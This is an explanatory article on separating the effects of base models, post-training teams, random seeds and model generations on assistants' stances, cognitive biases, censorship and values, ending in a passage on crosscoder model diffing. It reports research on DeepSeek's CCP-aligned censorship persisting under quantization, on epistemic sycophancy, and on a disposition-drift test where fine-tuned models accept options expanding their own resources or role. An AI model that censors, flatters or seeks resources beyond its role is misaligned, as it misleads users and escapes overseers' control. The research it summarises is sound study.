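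A finished base model can also be the wrong baseline, since it may have learned assistant-like behavior before post-training began, as OLMo-3 did in Huang and Cai's study. Suppose a developer adds assistant-style text late in pretraining, which moves the model 1 point to the left, and post-training moves it another 2. Comparing the finished base with the assistant would show a shift of 2 points, although the developer's choices produced a shift of 3. If other models wrote some of the added text, that 1-point shift may not have originated with this developer. A checkpoint from before the assistant-style text was added would be a better baseline, but few developers publish one.

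Outsiders can't test the base models behind most commercial assistants, but Google DeepMind's experiments show that a company can run the comparison on its own closed models. A company running such experiments could add opinion questions at little extra cost, since it would already have done the most expensive part, training a separate version with SFT alone.

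## Comparing models that different teams built on the same base

When two teams post-train the same base model and their assistants answer differently, the teams' work must explain at least part of the difference, because both started with whatever slant the base picked up in pretraining. The base may still contribute, since one team's training can bring out a leaning that the other's suppresses.

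But two teams usually differ in their data, their algorithms and how long they train, and each of these can matter by itself. For example, *Value Drifts* found that training one model on the same preference data with DPO and with PPO produced very different views on immigration. The assistants may also run with different default system prompts. Each released model also comes from a single random seed, which sets the order of the training examples and the starting values of any newly added weights. Comparing one assistant from each team therefore measures the combined effect of all these differences, including chance variation from the seed.

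### Two bases and two teams

In a fuller design, each team post-trains more than one base. Suppose teams A and B each post-train bases X and Y, and a researcher scores the four assistants' support for a wealth tax from 0 to 100.

| | Team A | Team B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base X | 64 | 52 | 58 |
| Base Y | 54 | 50 | 52 |
| Average | 59 | 51 | |

The *base effect* is the difference between the row averages, 58 − 52 = 6. The *team effect* is the difference between the column averages, 59 − 51 = 8. The *interaction* measures how much the team effect depends on the base. Team A's assistant scores 12 points above team B's on base X but only 4 points above it on base Y, so the interaction is 12 − 4 = 8. With an interaction this large, the average team effect of 8 describes neither base well.

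Most large developers post-train only their own bases. If team A owned X and team B owned Y, an outsider would see only the scores of 64 and 50. The gap of 14 is the sum of the base effect and the team effect, but the outsider couldn't work out the size of each from those two scores alone.

Now suppose that repeating any of the four training runs with a new seed would change its score with a standard deviation of 5 points. The base effect and the team effect each compare two averages of two scores, which gives them a standard error of 5. The interaction adds and subtracts four separate scores, so its standard error is 10. None of the three effects reaches two standard errors, and a second set of runs could easily look like this:

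| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Base X | 57 | 55 |
| Base Y | 58 | 47 |

The base effect is now 3.5, the team effect is 6.5 and the interaction is −9. The choice of team mattered more on base X in the first set and on base Y in the second.

Adding seeds reduces the standard errors, but slowly. With three seeds per combination, the standard error is 2.9 for the team effect and 5.8 for the interaction. Getting the interaction's standard error below half of its original size of 8 takes seven seeds per combination, or 28 training runs. Someone comparing released assistants has only one run from each team and can't repeat it.

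### Cross-tuning OLMo and T5

Itzhak and colleagues filled in such a table for cognitive biases, the systematic errors of judgement that psychologists have documented in people. Their bases were OLMo-7B and Google's T5-11B. Google had turned T5 into an assistant by training it on Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks. OLMo's makers had used Tulu-2, which consists largely of conversations between users and assistants. Cross-tuning also trains each base on the other's dataset. The team trained each of the four combinations with three seeds, which produced 12 models.

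The study measured 32 biases by comparing answers to matched prompts. In a test of anchoring, one prompt asks a manager what share of the available resources to allocate to a project. The other first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74%. The score runs from −1 to 1 and is positive if the added question moves the answer in the same direction as it moves people's answers. All the biases except the certainty effect and belief bias had 200 scenarios each, with five variants per scenario. The certainty effect is a preference for a sure outcome over a better gamble, and belief bias is judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable.

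The team then treated each model's 32 scores as the coordinates of a point, and tested whether points lie closer together when the models share a base or when they share instruction data. Their main measure was the *silhouette score*. For each model, let $a$ be its average distance to the other models in its group and $b$ its average distance to the models in the other group. The model's silhouette is

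$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

and the score for a grouping is the average over all models. A score near 1 means tight, well-separated groups, a score near 0 means that the groups overlap, and a negative score means that models are typically closer to the other group than to their own.

Grouping the models by base gave a score of 0.104, grouping by instruction data gave 0.028, and random groups averaged 0.014. Both groupings scored low, and neither separates the models cleanly. Two models with the same base were 1.183 apart on average, compared with 1.327 for two with different bases, so sharing a base made models about 11% closer. Sharing instruction data made them about 4% closer.

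The base effect is still probably real. When the team shuffled the labels 100 times, the score for bases differed clearly from the shuffled scores, but the score for instruction data did not. A finer analysis, with a separate score for every scenario, gave 0.066 for bases and 0.034 for instruction data, and both differed clearly from the shuffled scores. In that analysis, a clustering algorithm that received no labels also split the models by base, with two exceptions.

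### What the individual seeds show

Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of the biases and that training randomness adds a little variability. They also published the scores for every seed, so readers can calculate the effects for each bias. In the table below, the base effect is OLMo minus T5, the data effect is Tulu-2 minus Flan, and the last column is the typical standard deviation between seeds.

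| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan | Base effect | Data effect | Interaction | Seed SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Halo effect | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Status quo bias | −0.23 | 0.01 | −0.02 | 0.19 | −0.20 | −0.22 | −0.03 | 0.26 |

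The framing effect (answering differently when the same facts are worded differently) fits the team's conclusion well, because it depends on the base and hardly on the training data. Loss aversion depends on the data instead, since both bases show it after training on Tulu-2 and neither does after training on Flan. For the halo effect, in which one good trait influences the whole judgement, Tulu-2 produced a higher score than Flan on OLMo and a lower one on T5. The status quo bias scores are mostly noise. Three runs of OLMo on Tulu-2, differing only in seed, scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27.

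The same calculation for all 32 biases divides the total variation among the 12 models as follows:

| Source | Share of the variation | Share that seed noise alone would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 20% | 7% |
| Instruction data | 13% | 7% |
| Interaction | 11% | 7% |
| Seed | 56% | |

Randomness may have a small effect on a scale from −1 to 1, but it accounts for more of the difference between these models than base and data combined. After allowing for noise, the base effect is about twice the data effect, a smaller lead than the silhouette scores suggest. Two of the 32 biases, the framing effect and belief bias, account for 42% of the base effect, and negativity bias, the noisiest, accounts for 38% of the data effect. The experiment supports the conclusion that pretraining matters more, but not that it determines the biases.

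### How far the result extends

The experiment may understate the effect of instruction data, because full fine-tuning on the full dataset may change a model much more than these runs did. To save computing time, the team used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a smaller set of added ones, and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. Their models kept at least 85% of the original assistants' improvement on a test of general knowledge, but they reproduced the biases less well. Their bias scores, averaged over seeds, correlated 0.49 with those of the original OLMo assistant and 0.59 with those of Flan-T5. The original Flan-T5 scored 0.50 on belief bias and 0.86 on status quo bias, while T5 trained on the reduced Flan averaged 0.10 and 0.19. Some of this mismatch is seed noise, since each original model is also a single run.

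The two bases also differ in several ways, any of which could explain the base effect. T5 processes the prompt in a separate part of the network before generating text, while OLMo uses the same part for both, and the two differ in size and pretraining text. Extra seeds improve the estimates for these two bases, but they can't show how much other bases differ.

Itzhak and colleagues partly address both problems with a check on six fully fine-tuned models released by other groups. Three start from Llama-2-7B and three from Mistral-7B, and each set includes at least one model trained on Tulu-2 and one trained on ShareGPT conversations. Grouping the models by base gave a silhouette score of 0.096, and grouping them by training data gave 0.014. This is encouraging, because the two bases are the same size and similar in design. However, with only six models, no permutation test could give a p-value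 below 0.10. All three Mistral models also came from one team, which made none of the Llama-2 models, so the check can't separate the effect of the base from the effect of the team.

### Preference training on different bases

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) also found a base effect in *reward models*, which score an assistant's responses during preference optimization and so determine what the assistant learns to prefer. Developers usually make reward models by further training an existing language model. In the paper's experiments, ten reward models scored possible one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Those built on Google's Gemma gave higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love", and those built on Meta's Llama gave higher scores to words about individual achievement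 and freedom. One developer had trained a reward model on each base with the same preference data, and the top answers were variations of "Love" for Gemma and of "Freedom" for Llama.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on both bases with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between Gemma and Llama narrowed for about the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 pairs from a larger dataset, and even that many did not close the gap between Qwen and the other two.

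These reward models started from Google's and Meta's finished assistants, so some of the gap could come from those companies' post-training. But the pretrained versions of the same two models ranked the words in the same pattern, so pretraining is the more likely origin. The team fixed the random seeds, which makes the results reproducible but doesn't show how much a different seed would have changed them. The agreement across datasets and model sizes is better evidence that the gap is not an accident of one run. In all 21 pairings of three Gemma assistants with seven Llama assistants, Llama leaned towards "Freedom" relative to "Love".

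The starting model is a bigger problem in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), where it seemed to matter more than the preference dataset or the training algorithm. The study tested all eight combinations of two starting models, two datasets and two algorithms (DPO and PPO). Each model had to choose what a speaker would say about, for example, a friend's cake, given the speaker's honest opinion in stars. The team then estimated how much weight the model put on being informative, being kind, and appearing to be both. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training.

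Murthy and colleagues describe this as a persistent effect of the base model and its pretraining data. But the starting models were Alibaba's and Meta's instruction-tuned assistants, and the study doesn't separate out the effect of those companies' post-training. The remaining difference could partly reflect the original developer's house view, which the second team's training didn't fully remove.

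The base model's influence does not persist in every study. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) examined how the opening words of a prompt change which response a reward model prefers. The underlying language models had different biases before preference training, but the reward models built on them ended up with similar ones. The paper attributes the final biases mainly to training.

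### Why stances followed the data

These results seem to conflict with the finding that SFT data quickly sets a model's stances. *Value Drifts* also used a crossed design, training two Llama and two Qwen bases on both WildChat and Alpaca, and the models' stances followed the dataset.

Part of the conflict is only apparent, because *Value Drifts* compares only the stages of post-training. Its claim that SFT establishes a model's values means that SFT matters more than later preference optimization. The claim provides little evidence about how SFT compares with the base.

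A stance score records the position of an answer, while a cognitive bias score records the difference between two answers. A dataset that teaches a model to be noncommittal moves its stance towards neutral, but may hardly change its anchoring score if the answers with and without the anchor shift by the same amount. The tests that Itzhak and colleagues used therefore barely detect a kind of change that stance scores detect easily.

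The datasets also differ in how directly they address the trait. WildChat's relevant examples were mostly neutral and Alpaca's mostly supportive, so they teach a model clearly different stances on immigration. Flan and Tulu-2 were not chosen to differ on anchoring or status quo bias, and they may not differ much. If they don't, a large data effect in one study and a small one in the other would reflect how different the datasets were, and would be weak evidence of how deeply each trait is rooted. Finally, *Value Drifts* changed all of the model's weights, while the main cross-tuning experiment used LoRA.

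One experiment could decide between these explanations. Researchers would train two bases of the same size and architecture on sets of responses to the same prompts. Some sets would differ in stance on political questions, and others would differ by a similar amount in how strongly the responses show a cognitive bias. The researchers would train each base on each set with both LoRA and full fine-tuning, using at least five seeds for each combination, and measure both traits in every model.

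| If the difference comes from | Stances should follow | Cognitive biases should follow |
|---|---|---|
| The trait | The data | The base, even when the datasets differ strongly |
| The training method | The data with full fine-tuning, the base with LoRA | The data with full fine-tuning, the base with LoRA |
| How strongly the datasets differ | The data | The data |

The third explanation looks most likely. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* found that a model's answers changed most on questions its training examples covered. If that is right, base models should matter most for habits that post-training did not target, and least for the contested subjects on which companies write guidelines.

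### Assistants already on the market

Comparing released assistants tests everything their teams did differently at once, without controls. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) compares Meta's own Llama 3.1 assistants with ones that the Allen Institute for AI, which also makes OLMo, post-trained from the same bases. The table gives average scores on six safety tests, where higher is safer.

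| Base | Tülu 3 | Meta's assistant | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.5 | 75.2 | +10.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.3 | 76.5 | +11.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 86.7 | 86.8 | −0.1 |

Testing only the two smaller sizes would show a clear team effect, but testing only the largest would show none. Nous Research's Hermes 3, built on the 405B base, scored 65.8. Models that three teams built from the same weights therefore differed by as much as 21 points, so the base does not determine how safe an assistant will be.

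The comparison favours Tülu 3 somewhat, because its team used these tests to guide development. Lambert and colleagues kept separate tests for a final check of other skills, but none for safety. An average over six tests is also a poor measure of judgement, since two assistants can refuse very different requests and get the same score. Huang and Cai compared when Hermes-3 and Meta's assistant each abandon a moral verdict, which is closer to a test for a house view.

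The Tülu 3 release would allow a better test, because it includes the checkpoints after SFT, DPO and the final reinforcement learning stage, along with the data and code. For the 405B model, the safety scores at these three checkpoints were 87.7, 85.5 and 86.7. A researcher could ask each checkpoint and Meta's assistant the same opinion questions, find the stage at which the two teams' models start to differ, and rerun that stage with new seeds.

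The most useful comparison for studying DeepSeek's political censorship is between two models built on Meta's weights. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) searched for the topics that each of several models refuses to discuss. The models included Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-R1-70B, which DeepSeek made by training the same Llama model further to reason. The two refused substantially different topics. On some of its refused topics, DeepSeek's version skipped its reasoning and gave what looked like memorised answers in line with the positions of the Chinese Communist Party.

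This is strong evidence that DeepSeek's training can produce the censorship even on a base model that DeepSeek didn't pretrain. It doesn't show whether the full-size R1's base model already had the same tendency. Nor does it show whether the tendency is particular to DeepSeek or common to Chinese developers. Comparing two smaller models could help with the second question. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B share a Chinese base and come from two Chinese companies, so neither the base nor national rules would explain a difference in how they handle Taiwan or Tiananmen.

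Researchers also need to check where each model runs. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) tested R1 and several other models on 100 questions about subjects sensitive in China. R1's answers differed from the other models' in all ten categories, but those from a version of R1 hosted by Amazon did not. The two versions were nearly indistinguishable on sensitive questions about American politics. If a researcher tests one team's model through the developer's own service and another's through an outside host, part of the difference between the teams' models may come from the host.

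### Retraining a finished assistant

Perplexity built R1 1776 from the finished R1 rather than from its base. According to Naseh and colleagues, the company identified about 300 censored topics and retrained R1 with 40,000 prompts about them in several languages. R1 and R1 1776 differ only by this added training, so comparing them measures its effect on a model that already has DeepSeek's training. A same-base pair instead estimates the difference between two teams' effects, $d_A - d_B$ in the notation of the additive model.

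Comparing models built on the same base helps show how firmly a tendency is fixed. *Six misconceptions about large language models* describes several attempts to remove R1's censorship, some by retraining on factual answers and others by editing or deleting the weights most associated with it. These attempts reduced refusals and mostly preserved the model's other abilities, which suggests that the censorship can be at least partly separated from the rest of R1.

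Censorship may be harder to erase than to suppress, however. Rager and colleagues also tested a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776 and found that it resisted censorship at full precision. But they could again draw out refusals in line with the Chinese Communist Party's positions from a quantized copy, whose weights are rounded to take up less memory. Rounding adds no political content, so Perplexity's training had probably suppressed the censorship without removing it. Many people run open models in quantized form, and a comparison of R1 with R1 1776 could give different results depending on which copy the researcher downloads.

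## Following a tendency across a developer's model generations

Outsiders can't repeat a company's training run with a new seed to see whether a tendency was an accident. The nearest substitute is to check the company's next generation of models, which is usually trained with new data and a new seed, and often from a new base model. A tendency that persists through all these changes is unlikely to be a fluke of one run.

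It can still be a coincidence. If a developer had no lasting tendency, each of its models would be equally likely to fall above or below the average of its contemporaries. The chance that $k$ successive models all fall on the same side would be

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^k = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{k-1}$$

which is one in four for three generations. A researcher who followed 20 unrelated topics would therefore expect about five to look persistent by luck alone.

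### What can carry a tendency forward

Developers carry a lot over from one model generation to the next, so successive generations are not independent. The simplest way this happens is by reusing training data. In *Value Drifts*, the choice of SFT dataset largely determined a model's stance on immigration, so a developer that trains a new base model on its old examples may well reproduce the old stance. A developer can also keep its reward models or build new ones from its own assistants. Christian and colleagues found that reward models retain some preferences of the models they are built on.

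Written guidelines can last even longer than data. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* describes a test of ethical dilemmas called Philosophy Bench, in which Claude models from version 4.5 onwards were the most strongly *deontological*, meaning they kept to moral rules even when breaking one might do more good. Claude Opus 4.7, which was also one of the test's three judges, carried out only 24% of requests that would break such a rule. Claude differed most from other models on honesty, and its constitution sets standards of honesty well above ordinary human ones. This fits the idea that guidelines preserve the tendency across models, but Anthropic's staff and some of its data probably carried over too.

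Earlier models can also pass on a tendency, because they write and grade training data for later ones. A model that picked up an odd opinion by chance could pass it to every successor without anyone choosing it, much as the habit of mentioning goblins persisted across OpenAI's models. Persistence is therefore evidence that a tendency didn't arise by chance separately in each generation, but it isn't evidence against a single early accident that the company has copied into later models.

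A tendency may also change when models learn from text written by earlier models. *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025) trained chains of models this way. When the text was political tweets, later models stayed on political topics but became less strongly partisan, partly because they wrote more neutral tweets. A slant passed on only through model-written text may therefore fade within a few generations.

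### A procedure for comparing generations

A fair comparison uses the same questions, wording and judge for every model, all chosen before anyone sees the results. The researcher also records the dated version of each model, because a product name can refer to different models in different months. This does not catch every change. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that one component of a model's moral judgements halved in seven weeks while the model's identifier stayed the same. The researcher also has to score each model while it is available because, as the Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out, researchers typically can't recover a chatbot's past answers.

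The models being compared should match in size and in whether they reason before answering. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) shows how much the reasoning setting can matter. Kaplan fine-tuned copies of Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, then asked whether they would take options that expanded their own resources or role. With reasoning off, the share of acceptable answers was 30.4 percentage points lower for a copy trained on three-quarters harmful advice than for a copy trained only on correct advice. With reasoning on, it was only 1.2 points lower. Comparing an old model that answers directly with a new one that reasons could therefore hide a real change or suggest one that didn't happen.

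Kaplan also recommends a *null test*, which compares two samples from the same model to see how large a difference noise can produce. He notes that earlier studies of behavioural drift, including Naser's study of moral values across editions of 14 models, don't give the smallest change they could detect.

*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) tracked chatbots' scores for presidential actions over several weeks. After 25 days, the scores from Gemini, Claude Sonnet and two settings of Claude Opus had drifted by 0.46 to 0.62 points. Scores from these models differed from other models' scores on the same day by 0.67 to 0.88 points, except that the two Opus settings differed from each other by only 0.38. Differences between models were therefore larger than the drift, but not by much.

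The last step is to subtract the trend common to all developers. In this invented example, three developers each have an old and a new model, scored from 0 to 100 for support on four topics. The number in brackets is how far the score is from the average of the three models in that generation.

| Topic | A, old | B, old | C, old | A, new | B, new | C, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth tax | 70 (+10) | 54 (−6) | 56 (−4) | 54 (+4) | 52 (+2) | 44 (−6) |
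| Gun control | 66 (−4) | 78 (+8) | 66 (−4) | 60 (−6) | 74 (+8) | 64 (−2) |
| Immigration | 61 (+6) | 53 (−2) | 51 (−4) | 58 (+8) | 46 (−4) | 46 (−4) |
| Nuclear power | 32 (−8) | 42 (+2) | 46 (+6) | 48 (−2) | 46 (−4) | 56 (+6) |

Developer A's support for a wealth tax fell by 16 points, but the average fell by 10, so only 6 points of the fall are specific to A. Developer B's support for gun control fell from 78 to 74, but the average also fell by 4 points, so B stayed first and 8 points above the average. A study that followed only B would have reported a change of view.

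To test for persistence across all four topics, the researcher correlates the models' scores in pairs:

| Pairs of models | Average correlation of raw scores | Average correlation of distances |
|---|---|---|
| Same developer, successive generations | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Different developers, same generation | 0.64 | −0.47 |

The raw scores hardly distinguish the two kinds of pair, mainly because almost every model supports gun control more than the other policies. The distances from the average separate them clearly, but this contrast is exaggerated because distances from an average always add up to zero. With three developers, this alone pushes the correlation between contemporaries towards about −0.5.

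A permutation test avoids the problem. It keeps the distances fixed and compares the correlation under the true matching of old models to new ones with the correlation under every other possible matching. Here the true matching gives the highest correlation, but with three developers there are only six matchings, so the p-value is 1/6, or 0.17. With four developers there are 24, so the p-value could be as low as 0.04.

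### Newer models with fewer failings

Bosnjakovic found fewer failings in the newer model in 26 of 30 comparisons, and all 26 were between different major versions. Smaller updates showed no such pattern.

| Developer | Major-version step | Newer model lower | Smaller update | Newer model lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 | 7 of 8 | GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 | 4 of 8 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash to 2.5 Flash | 8 of 8 | | |
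| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 8 | Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | 4 of 8 |
| xAI | Grok 3 mini to Grok 4 Fast | 4 of 6 | Grok 4 Fast to 4.1 Fast | 4 of 6 |

Bosnjakovic applied a sign test, which treats each comparison as an independent coin toss. A fair coin gives 26 or more heads in 30 tosses about three times in 100,000. But the 30 comparisons come from only four pairs of models, and many of the scales overlap. Counting each pair of models once gives four steps in the same direction, for a two-sided p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125.

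Meta is missing from the comparison, although its line-up also crossed a major version. On the four scales for which Bosnjakovic published Meta's individual scores, Llama 4 Scout scored *higher* than Llama 3.3 70B every time:

| Scale | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Deference to authority | 1.69 | 1.89 |
| Epistemic sycophancy | 1.48 | 1.51 |
| False balance | 1.34 | 1.44 |
| Defensiveness about consciousness | 1.60 | 1.68 |

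Counting Meta's step as a move in the opposite direction raises the p-value to 0.375. Scout and the 70B model may not belong to the same tier, and Scout scored lower than the small Llama 3.1 8B on all four scales. But Anthropic's step also changes tier, from the mid-sized Sonnet to the small Haiku. The apparent trend therefore depends on which models count as predecessor and successor.

The evidence for a contrast with smaller updates is also weaker than it looks. xAI shows no contrast, since both steps gave 4 of 6. Anthropic's "update" goes from its smallest tier to its flagship. Every smaller update also starts from the model that ended the major step, so if GPT-5 scored low by luck, the step up to it would look like an improvement and the step after it would look like a stall. With one run per model, we can't tell how much luck contributed.

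Bosnjakovic argues that the developers' order holds despite the trend, because Anthropic's oldest model defers less to authority than the newest models from most other developers. The published scores partly support this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored lower than Llama 4 Scout on three of the four scales and slightly higher on the fourth, false balance (1.45 against 1.44). A proper test would rank the developers separately within each generation, which requires a larger and better-matched set of models.

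### When the order does not hold

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Moving Target*, came closer to that test. They took three successive models from each of four open lines (Yi, Alibaba's Qwen, Mistral and Google's Gemma) and gave all 12 the same 200 questions from each of five tests of truthfulness, fairness and safety. They used three prompt templates for each test and averaged the results.

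Scores changed by an average of 8.0 percentage points from one model to the next, compared with about 2.2 points expected from sampling noise alone. The developers' rankings in successive generations had an average correlation of −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from random reordering (p = 0.54), and the leading line changed in nine of ten cases. On BBQ, a test of social bias, Qwen went from third to first to last, with scores of 40.7%, 65.0% and 43.0%.

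The calculation from the invented example can also be applied to the published scores. With each generation's average on each test subtracted, the correlation between successive models in a line was 0.41 for the first step and −0.26 for the second. A persistent signature should have made both correlations clearly positive.

This is good evidence that a score doesn't carry over automatically, but weaker evidence against house views, because the tests mostly have correct answers and the generations are uneven. Yi's last step is from a 6-billion-parameter model to a 9-billion-parameter one released at the same time, Gemma's models got larger at every step, and the three Mistral models are versions 0.1 to 0.3. Qwen's accuracy on the truthfulness test fell from 51.3% to 24.7% between two models of the same size, which may reflect a change in how the model handles the question format as much as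 a change in its views.

### Political questions

Most studies of whether political leanings persist across model generations follow OpenAI's models. *Is GPT-4 Less Politically Biased than GPT-3.5?* (2024) gave both models the Political Compass Test 100 times. The test places respondents on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from authoritarian to libertarian, and both models landed in the libertarian-left quarter. *“Turning right”?* (2025) ran an adapted version of the test over 3,000 times and found that newer ChatGPT models stayed in that quarter but moved significantly to the right. *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time* (Aksoy, Weber and colleagues, 2026), a case study of GPT models, also found that political biases both persisted and changed across updates.

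A model can move to the right on this kind of test without changing sides on any question. If a left-leaning model replaces "strongly agree" with "agree", it moves towards the centre, and so to the right. In the 2024 comparison, about 31% of GPT-3.5's answers were at the two ends of the response scale, compared with 3% of GPT-4's. Reporting how many answers changed sides would distinguish changes of position from changes in how strongly a model agrees or disagrees.

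The persistence is also poor evidence of a house view at OpenAI, because the assistants that Aldahoul and colleagues tested as voters all leaned the same way. When they classified answers in realistic political conversations, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash stayed neutral about as often as the older GPT models. A similarity between two versions of GPT may therefore not be specific to OpenAI. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* uses about 500 prompts to compare the company's own models, so it likewise can't show which changes were specific to OpenAI.

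*Changing Tunes* asked models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI 200 political questions every week for 36 weeks. Answers were generally neutral but drifted slightly to the right, and the models hedged more over time. The shifts often coincided with new versions, which suggests they came more from changes in the models than from random weekly variation. If all three companies' models drifted alike, the drift should be counted as part of the common trend rather than as one developer's house view.

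The clearest reversal comes from xAI. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots with political quizzes and found that only Grok had changed noticeably as politics in Washington shifted. Grok's political lean at one date is therefore a poor guide to its lean in another generation. A company that deliberately changes its model's politics still has a house view before the change and a different one after it, but a test of persistence will miss both.

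### Moral questions

*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) offers some of the better evidence that such tendencies persist. Kirgis asked 21 models from six developers to rate how wrong 116 acts were, from 0 to 4. Each act violated one kind of norm, such as care, fairness, loyalty or authority. In a plot of the main differences between models, each developer's models tended to cluster. OpenAI's models after GPT-3.5 Turbo formed a particularly distinct group, and the company's models gave disloyal acts especially low wrongness ratings.

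As models became larger and more capable, almost every developer's models also moved away from the average American respondent, treating disloyalty and disobedience as less serious and violations of care, fairness and liberty as more serious. This looks like a stable difference between developers on top of a shared trend, as with B's score on gun control in the invented example.

Kirgis identified the clusters by looking at the plot, without a permutation test, and the line-ups mix newer models with larger ones. Scoring also differed by developer. For xAI's models and most of OpenAI's, Kirgis multiplied each of the three most likely ratings by its probability and added the results. The other models' scores were averages of ten answers. The first method leaves out the less likely ratings, which can only lower a score. The effect is probably small and not specific to loyalty, but it makes models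 scored the same way look slightly more alike.

Among the 22 models in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), newer releases from most developers, including Meta, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI, tended to be more reluctant to break moral rules. Part of Claude's rule-keeping on Philosophy Bench may therefore reflect this general trend rather than something specific to Anthropic.

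Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Do LLMs Have Values?* that successive releases in one family have divergent value profiles. They put 150,000 survey queries to each of 106 models and scored the answers on ten basic values, such as achievement and benevolence. Their published rankings look more stable across releases when models of similar size are compared. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B had the same top three values in a different order, and Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-4B had the same top two in the same order.

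However, other developers' models show the same patterns. Meta's Llama-3.2-3B had the same top three values as Qwen2.5-3B, in the same order, and the three leading values of the larger Qwen models also led in GLM-4-9B and DeepSeek's chat model. Much of the tendency that persists across Qwen models seems to go with model size or to be common among assistants, though someone who followed only Qwen might have credited it to Alibaba.

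Zhang and colleagues also conclude that each family's answers become more concentrated with every generation. The trend is clearest when GPT-2, a base model, is the starting point. Among OpenAI's assistants, however, their measure of spread rises from 0.099 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.150 for GPT-5.

Among the political and moral studies that list model versions, the newest models compared with earlier generations are GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5, Grok 4.1 Fast, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. None of these studies includes the current flagship models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so it is unknown whether those models keep their predecessors' tendencies.

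## Comparing the internals of two models

A questionnaire can find only the differences its author thought to ask about. Bosnjakovic's 18 scales, for example, would not have detected the fondness for goblins in OpenAI's models. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) proposes addressing this problem with *model diffing*, named after the tools that show programmers which lines of a file have changed. Researchers compare what happens inside two models as they process the same text, and use the differences to decide which behaviours to test.

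### Features and steering

A model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents each token as a list of numbers called *activations* (4,096 of them in Llama-3.1-8B). A single number rarely corresponds to anything recognisable, but certain combinations do. A *feature* is one of these combinations, or in geometric terms, a direction in the space of activations. One feature might be active in text about hiking trails, and another in text about legal deadlines.

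A *sparse autoencoder* is a small separate network that finds features. It learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each set of activations from a few of them:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Here $x$ is the activations, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i$ is how active that feature is and $b$ is a constant. "Sparse" means that $f_i$ is zero for nearly all features on any one token. Researchers, or a language model they use, then read the passages where a feature is most active and write a short description of the feature.

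The description is a hypothesis about what the feature does, because a feature that is active in text about censorship may not contribute to the model censoring anything. *Steering* tests this hypothesis. The researcher adds or subtracts a multiple of $d_i$ in the activations while the model writes, and checks whether the response changes as expected from the description.

### How a crosscoder matches two models

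The 300th number in Llama's activations has nothing to do with the 300th in Qwen's, so we can't simply subtract one list from the other. A *crosscoder* solves this by learning one dictionary for both models:

1. Both models read the same text, and the researcher records a pair of activations for each token. If one model treats "1989" as one token and the other splits it into "198" and "9", the researcher uses the last token of each version.
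2. An encoder turns each pair into a single list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero.
3. Each feature has two directions, one for each model. Two *decoders* use these directions and the same list of strengths to rebuild each model's activations.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and the directions until both reconstructions are as accurate as possible.

The length of a feature's direction in each model then shows how much that model's reconstruction uses the feature. The *relative decoder norm* compares the two lengths:

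$$R_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^A \rVert}{\lVert d_i^A \rVert + \lVert d_i^B \rVert}$$

If the lengths are 3 in model A and 1 in model B, $R$ is 0.75. A value of 0.5 means both models use the feature equally, and a value of 1 means only model A uses it.

In addition to length, a shared feature's two directions can indicate a difference between the models if they point different ways, according to researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online series on interpretability.

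The main weakness of the crosscoder is that training favours shared features, because a feature that helps reconstruct both models' activations reduces the error twice. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) saw this in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* when they compared a Llama model with a Qwen model. The average $R$ was 0.89 for the 500 features that leaned most towards Llama and 0.17 for the 500 that leaned most towards Qwen, so even these features had some role in the other model.

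### Reserving features for each model

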